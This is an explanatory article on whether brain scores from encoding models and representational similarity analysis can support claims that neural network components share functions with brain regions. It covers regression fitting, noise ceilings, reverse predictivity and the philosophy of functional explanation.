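# Testing claims of functional analogy between neural networks and brains with encoding models and representational similarity

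## What a brain score is asked to show

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple, connected units. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of the brain. They present the same stimuli to a network and to a person or an animal, record what happens inside both, and measure how closely the two records agree. When the records agree well, they often conclude that the network, or one of its parts, performs the same function as something in the brain.

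A functional analogy is the claim that a part of one system does the same job in that system as a named part or faculty does in another. The usual evidence for it is a brain score, which is any number that measures how well a network's activations predict brain activity. Researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about how far a measure of prediction can support a claim about function.

### What researchers record

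The smallest part of a network is the unit. It multiplies the outputs of other units by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative totals with zero:

nᵢ(x) = N[ Σⱼ aⱼᵢ nⱼ(x) + b ]

Here x is the stimulus, nⱼ(x) is the output of unit j, aⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from j to i, b is the constant, and N is the nonlinear function. The result, nᵢ(x), is the activation of unit i. Cao and Yamins (2021) point out in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that vision scientists use the same formula as a provisional approximation of a real neuron's firing rate.

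Training sets a network's weights. Units at the same stage of processing form a layer, so a layer's response to a stimulus is a long list of activations, one for each unit. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers also contain attention heads. For each word or word fragment, a head computes how much to draw on each of the other words available to it (in most language models, only the earlier ones) and mixes in information from them in those proportions. A layer, a head and a single unit are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can pick out and alter.

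Recordings from brains are much coarser than recordings from networks. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of tissue typically two or three millimetres wide. Each voxel's signal combines the activity of a very large number of neurons, lags behind that activity and is spread over several seconds. Surgeons can also place electrodes on or in the brain, usually in patients with epilepsy. These record activity millisecond by millisecond, but only at the sites where the patient's treatment requires them. Neither method records a biological counterpart to a single network unit.

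Studies of language models usually look for a match in the language network, the set of brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. Researchers locate it in each person with a short "localiser" task that uses this contrast. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes the network's core as strongly interconnected frontal and temporal areas of the left hemisphere. These areas respond selectively to language, whether it is read or heard, and language causally depends on them. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) answered the review with a letter, and Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev replied, so a study that relies on the network's boundaries should at least name the task used to define them.

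Psychologists use "attention" for a person's selection of some of what reaches the senses, while engineers use it for a weighted average over words. The two may have something in common, but the shared word isn't evidence that they do, just as calling a unit a "neuron" isn't evidence that it works like a cell. Two parts with unrelated names can also do the same job. To claim a functional analogy, a researcher therefore has to describe what each part does without using the label.

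### Three ways of getting a number

An encoding model is a regression that predicts measured brain activity from a network's activations to the same stimuli. Suppose a volunteer reads several hundred sentences in a scanner. The researcher runs the same sentences through a network, takes the activations of one layer, and finds for each voxel the weighted sum of activations that best reproduces that voxel's responses. She then uses the same weights to predict responses to sentences not used in the fitting. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, or the share of variance the predictions account for. It is often expressed as a fraction of the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. Because each voxel gets its own weights, a layer with thousands of units makes the regression very flexible, and a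 good prediction may be partly due to that flexibility.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no such fitting. The researcher makes one representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) for the brain region and another for the layer. Each RDM lists, for every pair of stimuli, how different the system's responses to them are. A hundred stimuli give 4,950 pairs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two RDMs. Because both RDMs are organized by pairs of stimuli, the researcher doesn't have to match units to voxels.

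A brain-alignment benchmark applies one scoring procedure to many networks and ranks them. Brain-Score, the best-known example, began with still images and the visual areas that support object recognition, and later added language. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the procedure, comparing 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second video clips. For each pairing of model and brain region, it selects the layer that scored best on the training clips and scores that layer again on held-out clips. Researchers use such rankings to try to infer which architectures or training objectives make a network more brain-like. But a ranking only compares models with each other, so the top model may still perform a different function from the brain region it predicts best.

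Höfling and colleagues also ask for separate standards for networks used as tools and networks used as computational models of the brain. This separation resolves many disagreements that are only apparent. Someone who only needs to predict how a region will respond to a new video can take the score at face value. Problems arise when researchers also use the score as evidence about how the region works.

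### What it takes to have a job

The standard philosophical account of a functional role comes from *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975). On this account, a part has the function of doing φ in a system, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do ψ, if the part can do φ in that system and the analysis adequately explains the capacity for ψ partly by appeal to the part's capacity for φ. The heart functions as a pump because physiologists explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste partly by citing the heart's pumping. The heart also makes a noise with every beat, but making noise is not its function relative to this analysis because the noise is not part of any explanation of transport.

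A signal can predict a process accurately without helping to explain it. A microphone on the chest would predict very well when blood moves, because the heartbeat's sound and the pumping have a common source. A regression of blood flow on the recording would therefore score highly, even though the sound has no place in an analysis of how blood circulates.

The definition also makes every claim about function relative to a capacity. Cummins gives the example of a worker on an assembly line that makes several products, whose skill may be irrelevant to one product but be his function with respect to another. Likewise, an attention head may contribute to one ability of a language model but not to another. A complete functional analogy therefore has to name the component, what it does, the system it belongs to and the capacity it helps to explain, for both the network and the brain. Most published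 claims omit several of these. The account still allows such analogies. Cummins thought it plausible that a person's and a machine's capacity to solve a problem might have substantially the same explanation, since in such cases the organisation of the parts explains most of the capacity and the material explains little.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, ask for more. Under their model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint, or 3M, a model explains a phenomenon rather than redescribing it only if its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities and organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, argues against 3M as a condition on all explanation in neuroscience, and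 *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) gives cases from computational neuroscience that fit it badly. These objections concern whether a model can explain without mapping onto a mechanism, so they are little help to someone who claims that a particular component and a particular brain area do the same thing, because that claim already pairs one part with another.

Taken strictly, 3M seems to rule out artificial networks, because their units do not fire in spikes or divide into excitatory and inhibitory types. Cao and Yamins defend a more permissive version, 3M++, which is the most careful case available for taking brain scores seriously as evidence of mechanism. They add two requirements. The first allows a model to leave out details such as spikes and ion channels, as long as it still runs, meaning that it performs the task on new inputs of the kind the animal gets. A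 working image classifier meets this requirement, but a box-and-arrow diagram does not.

Cao and Yamins also propose that a network should be mapped to an animal's brain with the same kind of transformation used to map one animal's brain to another's. Even two monkeys need such a transformation, because no two have the same neurons. For higher visual areas it is usually linear, with each neuron in one animal modeled as a weighted sum of neurons in the corresponding area of the other. A linear encoding model does the same with the network's units in place of the second animal's neurons. On their account, a good linear fit is part of what a mapping consists in, and anyone who calls it mere correlation would need to explain why the same fit between two monkeys should count for more.

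Cao and Yamins take their strongest example from vision. They consider networks that have roughly as many layers as the brain's object-recognition pathway has areas, and that are trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The order of the layers matches the order of the brain areas whose responses they predict best. Middle layers best predict area V4, and later layers best predict the inferior temporal cortex, which is downstream of V4. In the 2014 work they cite, the predictions accounted for about half of the variance in inferior temporal responses, before any allowance for differences between animals. Cao and Yamins conclude that some such networks are reasonably good mechanistic models, but they concede that the remaining misfit matters and that the lack of feedback connections is a likely cause.

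Even on this permissive account, a high score is not enough. Cao and Yamins discuss a seven-layer network that other researchers trained to imitate a detailed biophysical simulation of a single neuron. The network accurately predicted the simulation's output on new data, but Cao and Yamins deny that it describes the neuron's mechanism, because its seven layers don't correspond to seven subsystems in the cell and its weights have no physical meaning. They also admit that linear maps are probably too loose for some purposes. For example, a linear map can change the proportion of neurons that respond selectively to faces, which is fairly stable across real brains.

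### Four claims behind one number

Statements such as "the model captures the language network" or "layer 7 explains inferior temporal cortex" can mean at least four things. These meanings require progressively more evidence, and different observations would count against each.

| Claim | What it asserts of a component and a brain region | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear readout | Weighted sums of the component's activations reproduce the region's responses | On new stimuli, the predictions do no better than predictions from simple properties of the stimulus or recording |
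| Matching similarity structure | Stimuli that evoke similar responses in the region evoke similar activations in the component | The two RDMs agree far less than the RDMs of two people, or agree only because of one crude division such as faces against everything else |
| Same computation | Both get from input to output by the same steps, at a stated level of description | The two diverge on stimuli designed to tell one procedure from another, or the stages in between do not correspond |
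| Same causal role | The component contributes to a capacity of the network what the region contributes to that capacity in the brain | Disabling the component leaves the capacity intact, or damages a different capacity from the one that suffers when the region does |

A brain region's responses can be read out linearly from a network layer even when the two have different similarity structures. Suppose a layer has two units. One is at +1 for animate things and −1 for inanimate things, and the other is at +10 for large things and −10 for small ones. The brain region responds only to animacy, at +1 or −1. A regression puts all its weight on the animacy unit and predicts the region perfectly. Similarity analysis instead compares the distances between stimuli, here a horse, a mouse, a lorry and a teaspoon. In the brain region, the horse is 0 from the mouse and 2 from the lorry. In the layer,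 it is 20 from the mouse and 2 from the lorry. Over all six pairs, the correlation between the two sets of distances is about −0.5. Both results are correct, but the regression score is perfect and the similarity score is below chance because the layer contains the animacy information while size dominates its geometry.

Cao and Yamins note that if two populations are linear transforms of each other in both directions, any simple linear decoder will perform equally well on either. But the researcher supplies the decoder, so equal performance does not show whether the rest of the network or brain uses the information.

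Saying that a network and a brain perform the "same computation" means little without a specified level of description. The cognitive scientists Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, observe that "the brain transforms its input nonlinearly" is true of every deep network and of everything the brain does. The claim of sameness is trivial at that level, and it is false for any two computations described in terms of transistors and ion channels. Researchers who study the internals of networks use the notion of causal abstraction for the levels in between. *Mechanistic?* (2024) explains it as the theory that a simpler, higher-level causal model can be a faithful simplification of the detailed one. Claiming that a network and a brain share a computation then means claiming that one higher-level model is faithful to both.

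The same-causal-role claim adds that the system uses the computation. A component could compute something correctly without anything downstream depending on it. At a finer grain, a system can also fill the same role without performing the same computation, as when an artificial pump replaces a heart but works by quite different internal steps. Evidence about use comes from intervention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) treats intervention as central to mechanistic explanation and lists biological precedents, including drugs that target particular receptors, brain stimulation, and animals bred without a gene. The negative result in the table needs careful interpretation, since a network may have spare components that compensate for a missing one.

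*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) proposes a similar hierarchy for language models, with separate tests for prediction, for relations across brain areas, for the effect of removing a candidate mechanism from the model's features, and for closeness to brain-to-brain reliability. Jia argues that none of these tests can substitute for another, which seems right. The finding that no model passed any of the tests deserves less weight, because it comes from one author's reanalysis of derived data, and recordings from other people's brains also failed the relational test on one of the three main datasets.

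### Why the inference does not run backwards

Guest and Martin reconstruct a pattern of argument that they find throughout the field:

- If a model correlates with human brain or behavioural data, then it does what humans do.
- This model correlates with the data.
- Therefore it does what humans do.

The argument is valid, so any fault must lie in its first premise, that a model does what people do if it correlates with human data. Guest and Martin think hardly anyone believes this. Their evidence is that nobody reasons from it in reverse, concluding that a model doesn't correlate with human data because it doesn't do what people do. For example, engineers can alter a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that a network labels it a gibbon. The network plainly isn't doing what humans do, so the premise implies that it never correlated with human data. Researchers conclude instead that the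 network needs adjusting. They do accept the converse, that a model will correlate with the data if it does what people do. But inferring from that premise and a high correlation that the model does what people do is deductively invalid. It affirms the consequent, as does inferring rain from a wet street because rain wets streets.

The inference fails because of multiple realisability: different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the time, but you can't learn what is inside one by studying the other.

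A defender can reply that scientists seldom mean such arguments as deductions. They infer the best available explanation, and that inference has the same logical form. Guest and Martin agree that the form is the same, but add that the inference works only when there are good candidate explanations to choose from. The remaining disagreement is about how much a high score should raise confidence that two parts share a role.

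The likelihood ratio is the probability of a high score if the role is shared, divided by the probability of a high score if it is not. Multiplying the odds of a shared role before the study by this ratio gives the odds after a high score. All the figures below, including the starting probability of 0.2, are invented for illustration.

| Invented case | High score if role shared | High score if not shared | Likelihood ratio | Probability of shared role, starting from 0.2 |
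| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 1.3 | 0.24 |
| Controls remove other routes to a high score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Controls also remove some real signal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.38 |

In the uncontrolled case, the analogy predicts a high score very well, yet obtaining one raises the probability that the analogy holds only from 0.20 to 0.24. This is because a high score would have a probability of 0.7 even if the analogy were false, since sentence length, word frequency or slow drift in the recording could produce it. Controls that lower this probability to 0.2 more than triple the evidential weight of the same score. They also make a low score more informative, so that it divides the odds by eight instead of three. However, as the last row shows, a control that removes part of what the brain region responds to will lower the probability of a high score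 even where the role is shared.

Guest and Martin anticipate the move to probabilities and reply that a probabilistic argument also fails if its premises are false. The example therefore uses only the conditional they accept, that a shared role leads to a high score, and includes multiple realisability in the middle column as a number that somebody has to estimate. Their objection then applies to any study that omits this number. Several disputes about these methods are also about this number. For instance, according to the contravariance argument, hard tasks leave few possible solutions, which amounts to saying that the number is small for networks that perform well.

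High scores from ten networks on the same recordings add less evidence than one might expect, because the scores are not independent. If sentence length drives one of them, it probably drives all ten, and together they may be little stronger evidence than a single score. Ten independent scores, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would multiply the odds by about 14.

Controls on the stimuli can raise the ratio only so far. Suppose the remaining 0.2 in the controlled case stands for components that carry the information found in the brain region but use it differently or not at all. Checks on sentence length, timing and word content can't rule out these components, because their scores don't depend on those factors. The ratio stays at 4.5 however many such checks the researcher adds. To separate these components from ones that share the region's role, she has to disable or alter them and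 see which of the network's capacities suffer.

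## Fitting an encoding model and reading its score

The steps a researcher takes between recording brain activity and reporting a score partly determine how often a network component scores highly without sharing a brain region's role. Any of these steps can change the score, though many look routine and papers often leave them to an appendix.

The method took its present form in 2014, when Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues applied it to the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques. They showed two monkeys 5,760 images of 64 objects, placed at varying positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds, and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Separately, and without using neural data, they searched thousands of candidate architectures for networks that categorized objects well. They then regressed each site's responses on the best network's activations. The top layer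 accounted for 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, well above earlier models.

They also found that the better a candidate network categorised objects, the better it tended to predict IT. They concluded that selecting a brain-inspired architecture for task performance is a good way to get IT-like responses. The trend supports that conclusion at least as much as the 48.5 per cent does, because it links a network's score to its ability to categorise objects. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, count the work among the first demonstrations that task-optimised networks predict these visual areas better than hand-designed models.

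### Preparing the two tables

Fitting an encoding model starts with two tables, each with one row per stimulus. The first holds brain responses, with a column for each voxel or recording site, and the second holds the neural network's activations, with a column for each unit.

The choice of stimuli determines how hard the test is. If half the images show faces and half show landscapes, the distinction between them may account for much of the variance in a visual area's responses, and almost any network that makes this distinction will score well. How the images are divided into training and test sets also matters. The 2014 set has 90 images per object on average, so a random division puts the same objects in both sets. A good score then shows that the fitted weights carry over to new positions and backgrounds. Testing whether they carry over to new objects requires holding back every image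 of some objects from training.

The researcher has to choose which time window of the neural response to predict. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) reports recordings from 131 IT sites in two monkeys that watched 300-millisecond videos. Feedforward networks, which pass information in only one direction, predicted a good part of the response between about 90 and 180 milliseconds after onset. They did markedly worse between about 480 and 570 milliseconds, when networks trained on video better predicted a subset of neurons. Scoring only the early window therefore makes feedforward networks look better than they are at predicting the full response, and averaging over the whole response hides the difference between the two windows.

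She also has to decide which sites to keep. A site that responds differently each time the same image appears is mostly noise, so researchers usually set a minimum reliability, measured by correlating a site's responses to one set of repeats with its responses to another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) sets the minimum at 0.3, which leaves 157 of 320 IT channels in one monkey and 141 of 256 in the other. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, require 0.7. Either cut-off is defensible, but the score then describes only the sites that passed. These may differ from the rest in more than noise, because a cell that responds to something the images rarely show will also look unreliable.

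In an image network, a convolutional layer applies the same set of small filters at every position, so one photograph can yield tens of thousands of activations or more. Averaging each filter's activations over positions makes the regression manageable but discards information about where things are. This loss matters most in brain regions whose responses depend on position. A language model produces a separate list of activations for every word fragment, while an fMRI study may have only one response per sentence. Researchers then either average over the fragments or use the last one, which in most language models is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence. For a continuous story, they must also allow for the slow blood response, usually by giving the regression several copies of the activations, each delayed by a different number of seconds. With four delays, 1,000 activations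 become 4,000 predictors.

The last decision before fitting is which layer to use. If a researcher tries every layer on the test data and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. Suppose twelve layers would all score exactly 0.50 on unlimited data, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the best of the twelve scores would average about 0.53. Real layers share the same test data, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but a gap of 0.03 could reorder a ranking. Choosing the layer on training data, as Höfling and colleagues did with their video clips, avoids the problem.

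### Fitting the weights

Networks usually have more units than the experiment has stimuli. With 5,000 units and 500 sentences, an ordinary regression can reproduce every training response exactly, even if somebody replaces the brain data with random numbers. Ridge regression prevents this by charging a price for large weights:

β̂ = argmin [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ² ] = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here yᵢ is the measured response to stimulus i, xᵢ is the list of activations for that stimulus, and X is the table of all those lists. β holds one weight for each unit, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the penalty. The formula applies after the researcher has subtracted each column's mean. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero.

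The ridge penalty shrinks the fit most along directions in which the activations vary least. It multiplies the ordinary least-squares fit along each principal component, a direction in which the units vary together, by d²/(d² + λ), where d² measures the variation in that direction. If λ is 10, a component with d² of 100 keeps 91 per cent of its fit, while one with d² of 1 keeps 9 per cent. So when two layers contain the same information, ridge favours the one that holds the brain-relevant part in its large components. Rescaling every unit to the same variance is therefore an easily overlooked modelling decision, since it changes which components are large and can change which layer scores higher.

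The researcher tests the model by cross-validation. She divides the stimuli into equal parts, called folds, fits the weights on all but one, predicts the responses in the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has served once as the test. She must also choose λ without looking at the test fold. For example, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* condensed the activations of each of 162 networks to 50 dimensions and predicted IT responses to 22,248 photographs using five folds. Within each training portion, it selected λ from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000,000. Condensing every network to the same number of dimensions also removes the advantage that a wider layer would otherwise have.

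Cross-validation guards against fitting noise in the training data. It cannot detect a nuisance feature present in both the training and test data, and it fails if the two sets aren't independent, as when samples from a continuous recording are shuffled before being split.

The usual score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured responses on the held-out stimuli. This ignores scale and offset, so a model whose predictions are exactly half the measured responses still scores 1. Measuring the share of variance left after subtracting the predictions would penalise that model. The two measures agree only when the predictions have the right scale.

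### Turning 0.50 into a share of the explainable variance

The Brain-Score benchmark for macaque IT derives from the 2014 work. The version that Kostousov and colleagues use has 168 recording sites and 3,200 images, with responses averaged over 50 presentations. Brain-Score's established procedure uses partial least squares instead of ridge regression. This method builds a few weighted sums of the activations, called components, choosing each to covary as strongly as possible with the neural responses, and predicts from those components alone. The benchmark uses 25 components, and this number limits the regression's flexibility, as λ does in ridge. With ten folds, each fit uses 2,880 images and each test uses 320. The benchmark's ceiling is 0.82.

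Suppose a network's predictions correlate with the responses at 0.50. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.82 gives 0.61, and a paper may report that the network "reaches 61 per cent of the noise ceiling". That figure is a ratio of correlations, and it has to be squared to give a share of variance. The predictions account for 0.50² = 25 per cent of the total variance and a perfect model would account for 0.82² = 67 per cent, so the network explains about 37 per cent of the explainable variance (equivalently, 0.61²). Few people would guess from "61 per cent" that nearly two-thirds of the explainable variance remains unexplained.

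The squaring also matters when comparing papers. The 2014 result of 48.5 per cent was already a share of explainable variance, so the figure to compare with the invented network's 0.61 is its square root, about 0.70. The invented network therefore does worse than the 2014 one, though comparing 0.61 directly with 48.5 per cent would suggest that it does better.

This assumes that 0.82 is the highest correlation any model could reach. It might instead be a reliability, the correlation expected between the averages of two complete sets of repeats. Two noisy averages correlate less with each other than either does with the noise-free signal, and the highest correlation a model can reach is the square root of the reliability. If 0.82 is a reliability, that maximum is 0.91, and the network reaches 0.55 of it and explains about 30 per cent of the explainable variance instead of 37.

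According to Maier and colleagues, van Bree and co-authors showed in 2025 that researchers often make this mistake, treating split-half reliability as a maximum correlation when it is a bound on explainable variance. Kostousov and colleagues correctly divide each correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities before squaring it. Since a network gives the same activations every time, its reliability is 1, and the geometric mean reduces to the square root of the brain's reliability. In notes to a later Brain-Score benchmark, the contributor calls the usual ceiling "internal consistency", which is a name for a reliability. Before relying on the 37 per cent, anyone converting a published Brain-Score figure should therefore check whether the code took a square root.

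### How far to trust the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the amount of averaging as well as on the brain region. For responses averaged over n repeats, Maier and colleagues give the true value under the simplest assumptions as

NC = √[ σₛ² / (σₛ² + σ_η²/n) ]

where σₛ² is the variance of the repeatable signal and σ_η² is the variance of the noise on a single repeat. Suppose the noise has ten times the variance of the signal. The ceiling is then 0.30 for a single presentation, 0.71 for an average of ten, and 0.91 for an average of fifty. The neurons are the same in all three cases. A ceiling estimated from heavily repeated images therefore says little, without correction, about images that the animal saw only once.

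The signal's variance is unknown, so researchers must estimate the ceiling from repeats. The most familiar way is to split the repeats at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the averages. Because each average uses only half the data, the Spearman–Brown formula corrects the correlation c to a reliability of 2c/(1 + c). The ceiling is the square root of that reliability. If the halves correlate at 0.50, the reliability is 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.82. If they correlate at 0.70, the reliability is 0.82 and the ceiling is 0.91. A reported 0.82 can therefore describe recordings of quite different quality, depending on whether it is a reliability or a ceiling.

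Maier and colleagues derived formulas for the main estimators, tested the estimators on simulated recordings with a known true ceiling, and compared the resulting patterns with three real datasets. The first had 12 repeats of 100 images from one fMRI participant, the second had 80 repeats of 200 images from one EEG participant, and the third had scans of 16 people who each watched the same 48-minute television episode. The crucial difference is whether repeats contain the same signal plus fresh noise or the signal itself varies. The signal varies between people, and may also vary to some extent between one person's sessions.

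| Estimator | How it works | How it errs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split-half with correction | Correlates the averages of two halves of the repeats, then corrects for the halved data | Too low when the signal varies between repeats; too high for weak signals in short recordings |
| Across-trial variance | Estimates the noise from the spread across repeats and subtracts it from the variance of the average | As above |
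| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlates each recording with the average of the others | Too low, and stays too low with any number of people if their signals differ |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Does the same, but includes the recording in the average | Usually too high for identical repeats; can be too low across people |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Fits a regression from other people's recordings to one person's, then extrapolates to an unlimited number of people | Too low when the recording is short for the number of predictors |

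A ceiling that is too low makes a model look too good. This matters most for the last method in the table, because Schrimpf and colleagues introduced it in the 2021 study that reported language models predicting nearly all of the explainable variance in some recordings of people reading sentences. Maier and colleagues show that the extrapolation assumes the estimate levels off quickly and ignores errors in the regression, both of which lower the ceiling. They suggest this may be why researchers often report models that score above such a ceiling, which no model could do if the ceiling were right.

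Suppose a language model scores 0.32 and the estimated ceiling is also 0.32. The model would appear to explain all the explainable variance. If the true ceiling is 0.45, however, the model reaches 0.71 of it and explains about half of that variance. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. If 0.32 is only a lower bound, the interval runs from 0.32 to 1, so the model could be excellent or rather poor.

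The ceiling estimate can also be too high. All of these estimators count noise shared across repeats, such as slow drift within a scanning run, as signal, so a good model appears to fall short. Maier and colleagues didn't test their results on language recordings, and in real data they could compare the estimators only with each other, since nobody knows the true ceiling. But the biases follow from the formulas, so anyone who claims that a model explains all the explainable variance should at least show that the result holds with a second estimator.

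The right ceiling also depends on what the model is meant to predict. A person's response to a film includes idiosyncrasies that recur every time she watches it, which a perfect model of her brain would have to predict but a model of what brains have in common would not. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes the second standard, under which a network passes if its activations differ from a brain's by no more than one individual's differ from another's. Suppose one monkey's IT could predict only 60 per cent of the explainable variance in another's. If a network predicted 50 per cent, a paper could truthfully report its score as either 50 per cent or five-sixths of what another monkey's IT predicts. Maier and colleagues agree that counting only shared signals would lower the true ceiling, but add that their estimators would still be biased downwards.

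### What a linear map can build

A high score shows that some weighted sum of the layer's units behaves like the recorded site, even if no single unit does.

Suppose a layer has eight units, each of which responds to one kind of object: horses, cows, dogs, sheep, cars, lorries, trains or bicycles. A site in the brain responds equally to all animals and to nothing else. With equal numbers of photographs of each kind, the best single unit correlates with the site at only 0.38. A regression that adds up the four animal units predicts the site perfectly, even for photographs not used to fit it, provided they show the same eight kinds of object. The grouping of the animals comes from the regression, which used the brain data to learn which units to combine, and not from the layer. A photograph of a goat would reveal this, because the site would respond to it but the sum of the four units would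 not.

Researchers can limit this freedom by choosing a more restrictive mapping than regression or by giving the regression fewer units. Kazemian (2025), in *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, lists alternatives to regression that range from matching units to neurons one to one, through methods that allow little more than a rotation, to nonlinear maps that allow more freedom than regression does. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) keeps the regression but varies the number of units available for predicting each neuron from 5 to 1,000, which reveals two patterns that a single score at 1,000 units would hide. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the gap between an untrained network and one trained with category labels narrows only when the regression can use hundreds of units. In V2, the next area, the networks differ mainly in how well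 their few most predictive units predict the neurons, and adding more units helps all the networks about equally.

Category-selective regions allow a more direct check. The fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other things, and so do some network units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that such units lack the stable response profiles of the corresponding brain regions. It also reports encoding models refitted after removing all of a layer's category-selective units, and others fitted on those units alone. In these tests, the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the face, body and scene regions. A layer can therefore predict the face area well without its face units, so a high score doesn't justify calling those units the network's face area.

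The usual linear score leaves open whether individual network units match individual neurons in the brain. Arend, Han and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for one-to-one matches and reported many of them in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, calling the results preliminary.

Cao and Yamins's defence still applies here, since predicting one monkey's responses from another's also takes a weighted sum of many neurons. But *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) points out that researchers can map responses between any two animals in either direction, and concludes that they should map in both directions when comparing a network with an animal.

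### Predicting the network from the neurons

The usual encoding model predicts brain responses from the network's units. The two-unit layer from the previous section, with its animacy and size units, perfectly predicts a region that responds only to animacy. If we instead predict the layer from the region, we predict the animacy unit perfectly and the size unit not at all, for an average score of 50 per cent. The forward score is the same whether the layer contains one irrelevant unit or a thousand, as long as there are enough data for the fit to give them zero weight.

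In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) turned this into a test by using macaque IT responses to predict network units. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 25 March 2026, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The researchers used 1,320 images of ten objects on natural backgrounds, and 300 more showing the same objects as outlines, drawings and other variations. A Brazilian press report, Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), says that the study covered 288 IT sites in two macaques, and that the macaques and 80 people performed the same 45 tasks of telling one object from another, which matches the number of possible pairs of ten objects.

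Networks that predicted about half of the variance in IT often contained many units that IT could not predict, whereas predictions from one monkey to the other worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar call the network units that IT predicted well "common" and the others "unique". Common units were also more closely related to behaviour. Their earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), reported that the best-predicted units tracked human and macaque performance at telling objects apart better than the worst-predicted ones did. The IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted best showed a similar advantage. Exame reports that greater network capacity and optimisation for a single task, which both help the forward score, lowered the reverse score. A ranking based on forward scores could therefore reward networks for adding dimensions that IT doesn't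 have.

The monkey-to-monkey comparison is the most important control here. Without it, sample size could explain the whole asymmetry, since a few hundred sites have to predict a layer of many thousands of units. The control only partly rules this out. It shows that a limited sample of IT is enough to predict other sites sampled in the same way, but a network unit might still have a counterpart among the many IT neurons that no electrode reached, or in another part of the brain. In York University's announcement, Muzellec said that the models rely on components "that the brain does not appear to use". This goes further than the measurement, which shows only that the recorded IT sites do not linearly predict those units.

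Reverse regression also moves the noise from the responses being predicted to the predictors. The targets are then exact, so the ordinary noise ceiling no longer applies. Brain-Score added a reverse benchmark in March 2026, based on its existing IT recordings. The contributor's description, *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (S4b1n3, 2026), explains that the benchmark uses the consistency of the neural predictors as its ceiling instead. That ceiling is 0.88, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, scores about 0.10.

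A higher reverse score doesn't necessarily mean a better model either. Kostousov and colleagues trained image networks with an added penalty that controls how quickly variance falls off from the largest principal component to the smaller ones. Steeper fall-off raised the reverse score, the share of variance in the chosen layer that IT could predict, from 12 to 29 per cent. The harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. The forward score fell, and the loss may have been considerable, though Kostousov and colleagues describe it as modest. If the 29 and 31 per cent figures describe the same models, the forward score must have ended near 33 per cent. The baseline figures imply that it started around 60 per cent, although rounding makes that estimate very loose.

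The layer's activity also became concentrated in fewer dimensions as the reverse score rose. This can make a layer easier to predict. In the two-unit example, deleting the size unit would raise the reverse score from 50 to 100 per cent without changing what the animacy unit computes.

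## Comparing similarity structure with RSA and related measures

RSA does not fit weights, so unlike a regression, it cannot create a grouping that a network layer lacks. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced the method in 2008. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), it was originally meant to let researchers compare activity across individuals, species and machines without first knowing how that activity produces behaviour.

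### From response patterns to a score

The researcher first lists the responses of every voxel in a brain region to each stimulus. Each list is a response pattern. The region's RDM entry for two stimuli is usually one minus the Pearson correlation of their patterns across voxels:

d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the pattern for stimulus i. The dissimilarity is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. Many studies use the Euclidean distance between the patterns instead. The layer's RDM uses patterns across units in the same way, and correlating the two RDMs gives the score:

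RSA = corr[ d_brain(i, j), d_network(i, j) ], over all pairs with i < j

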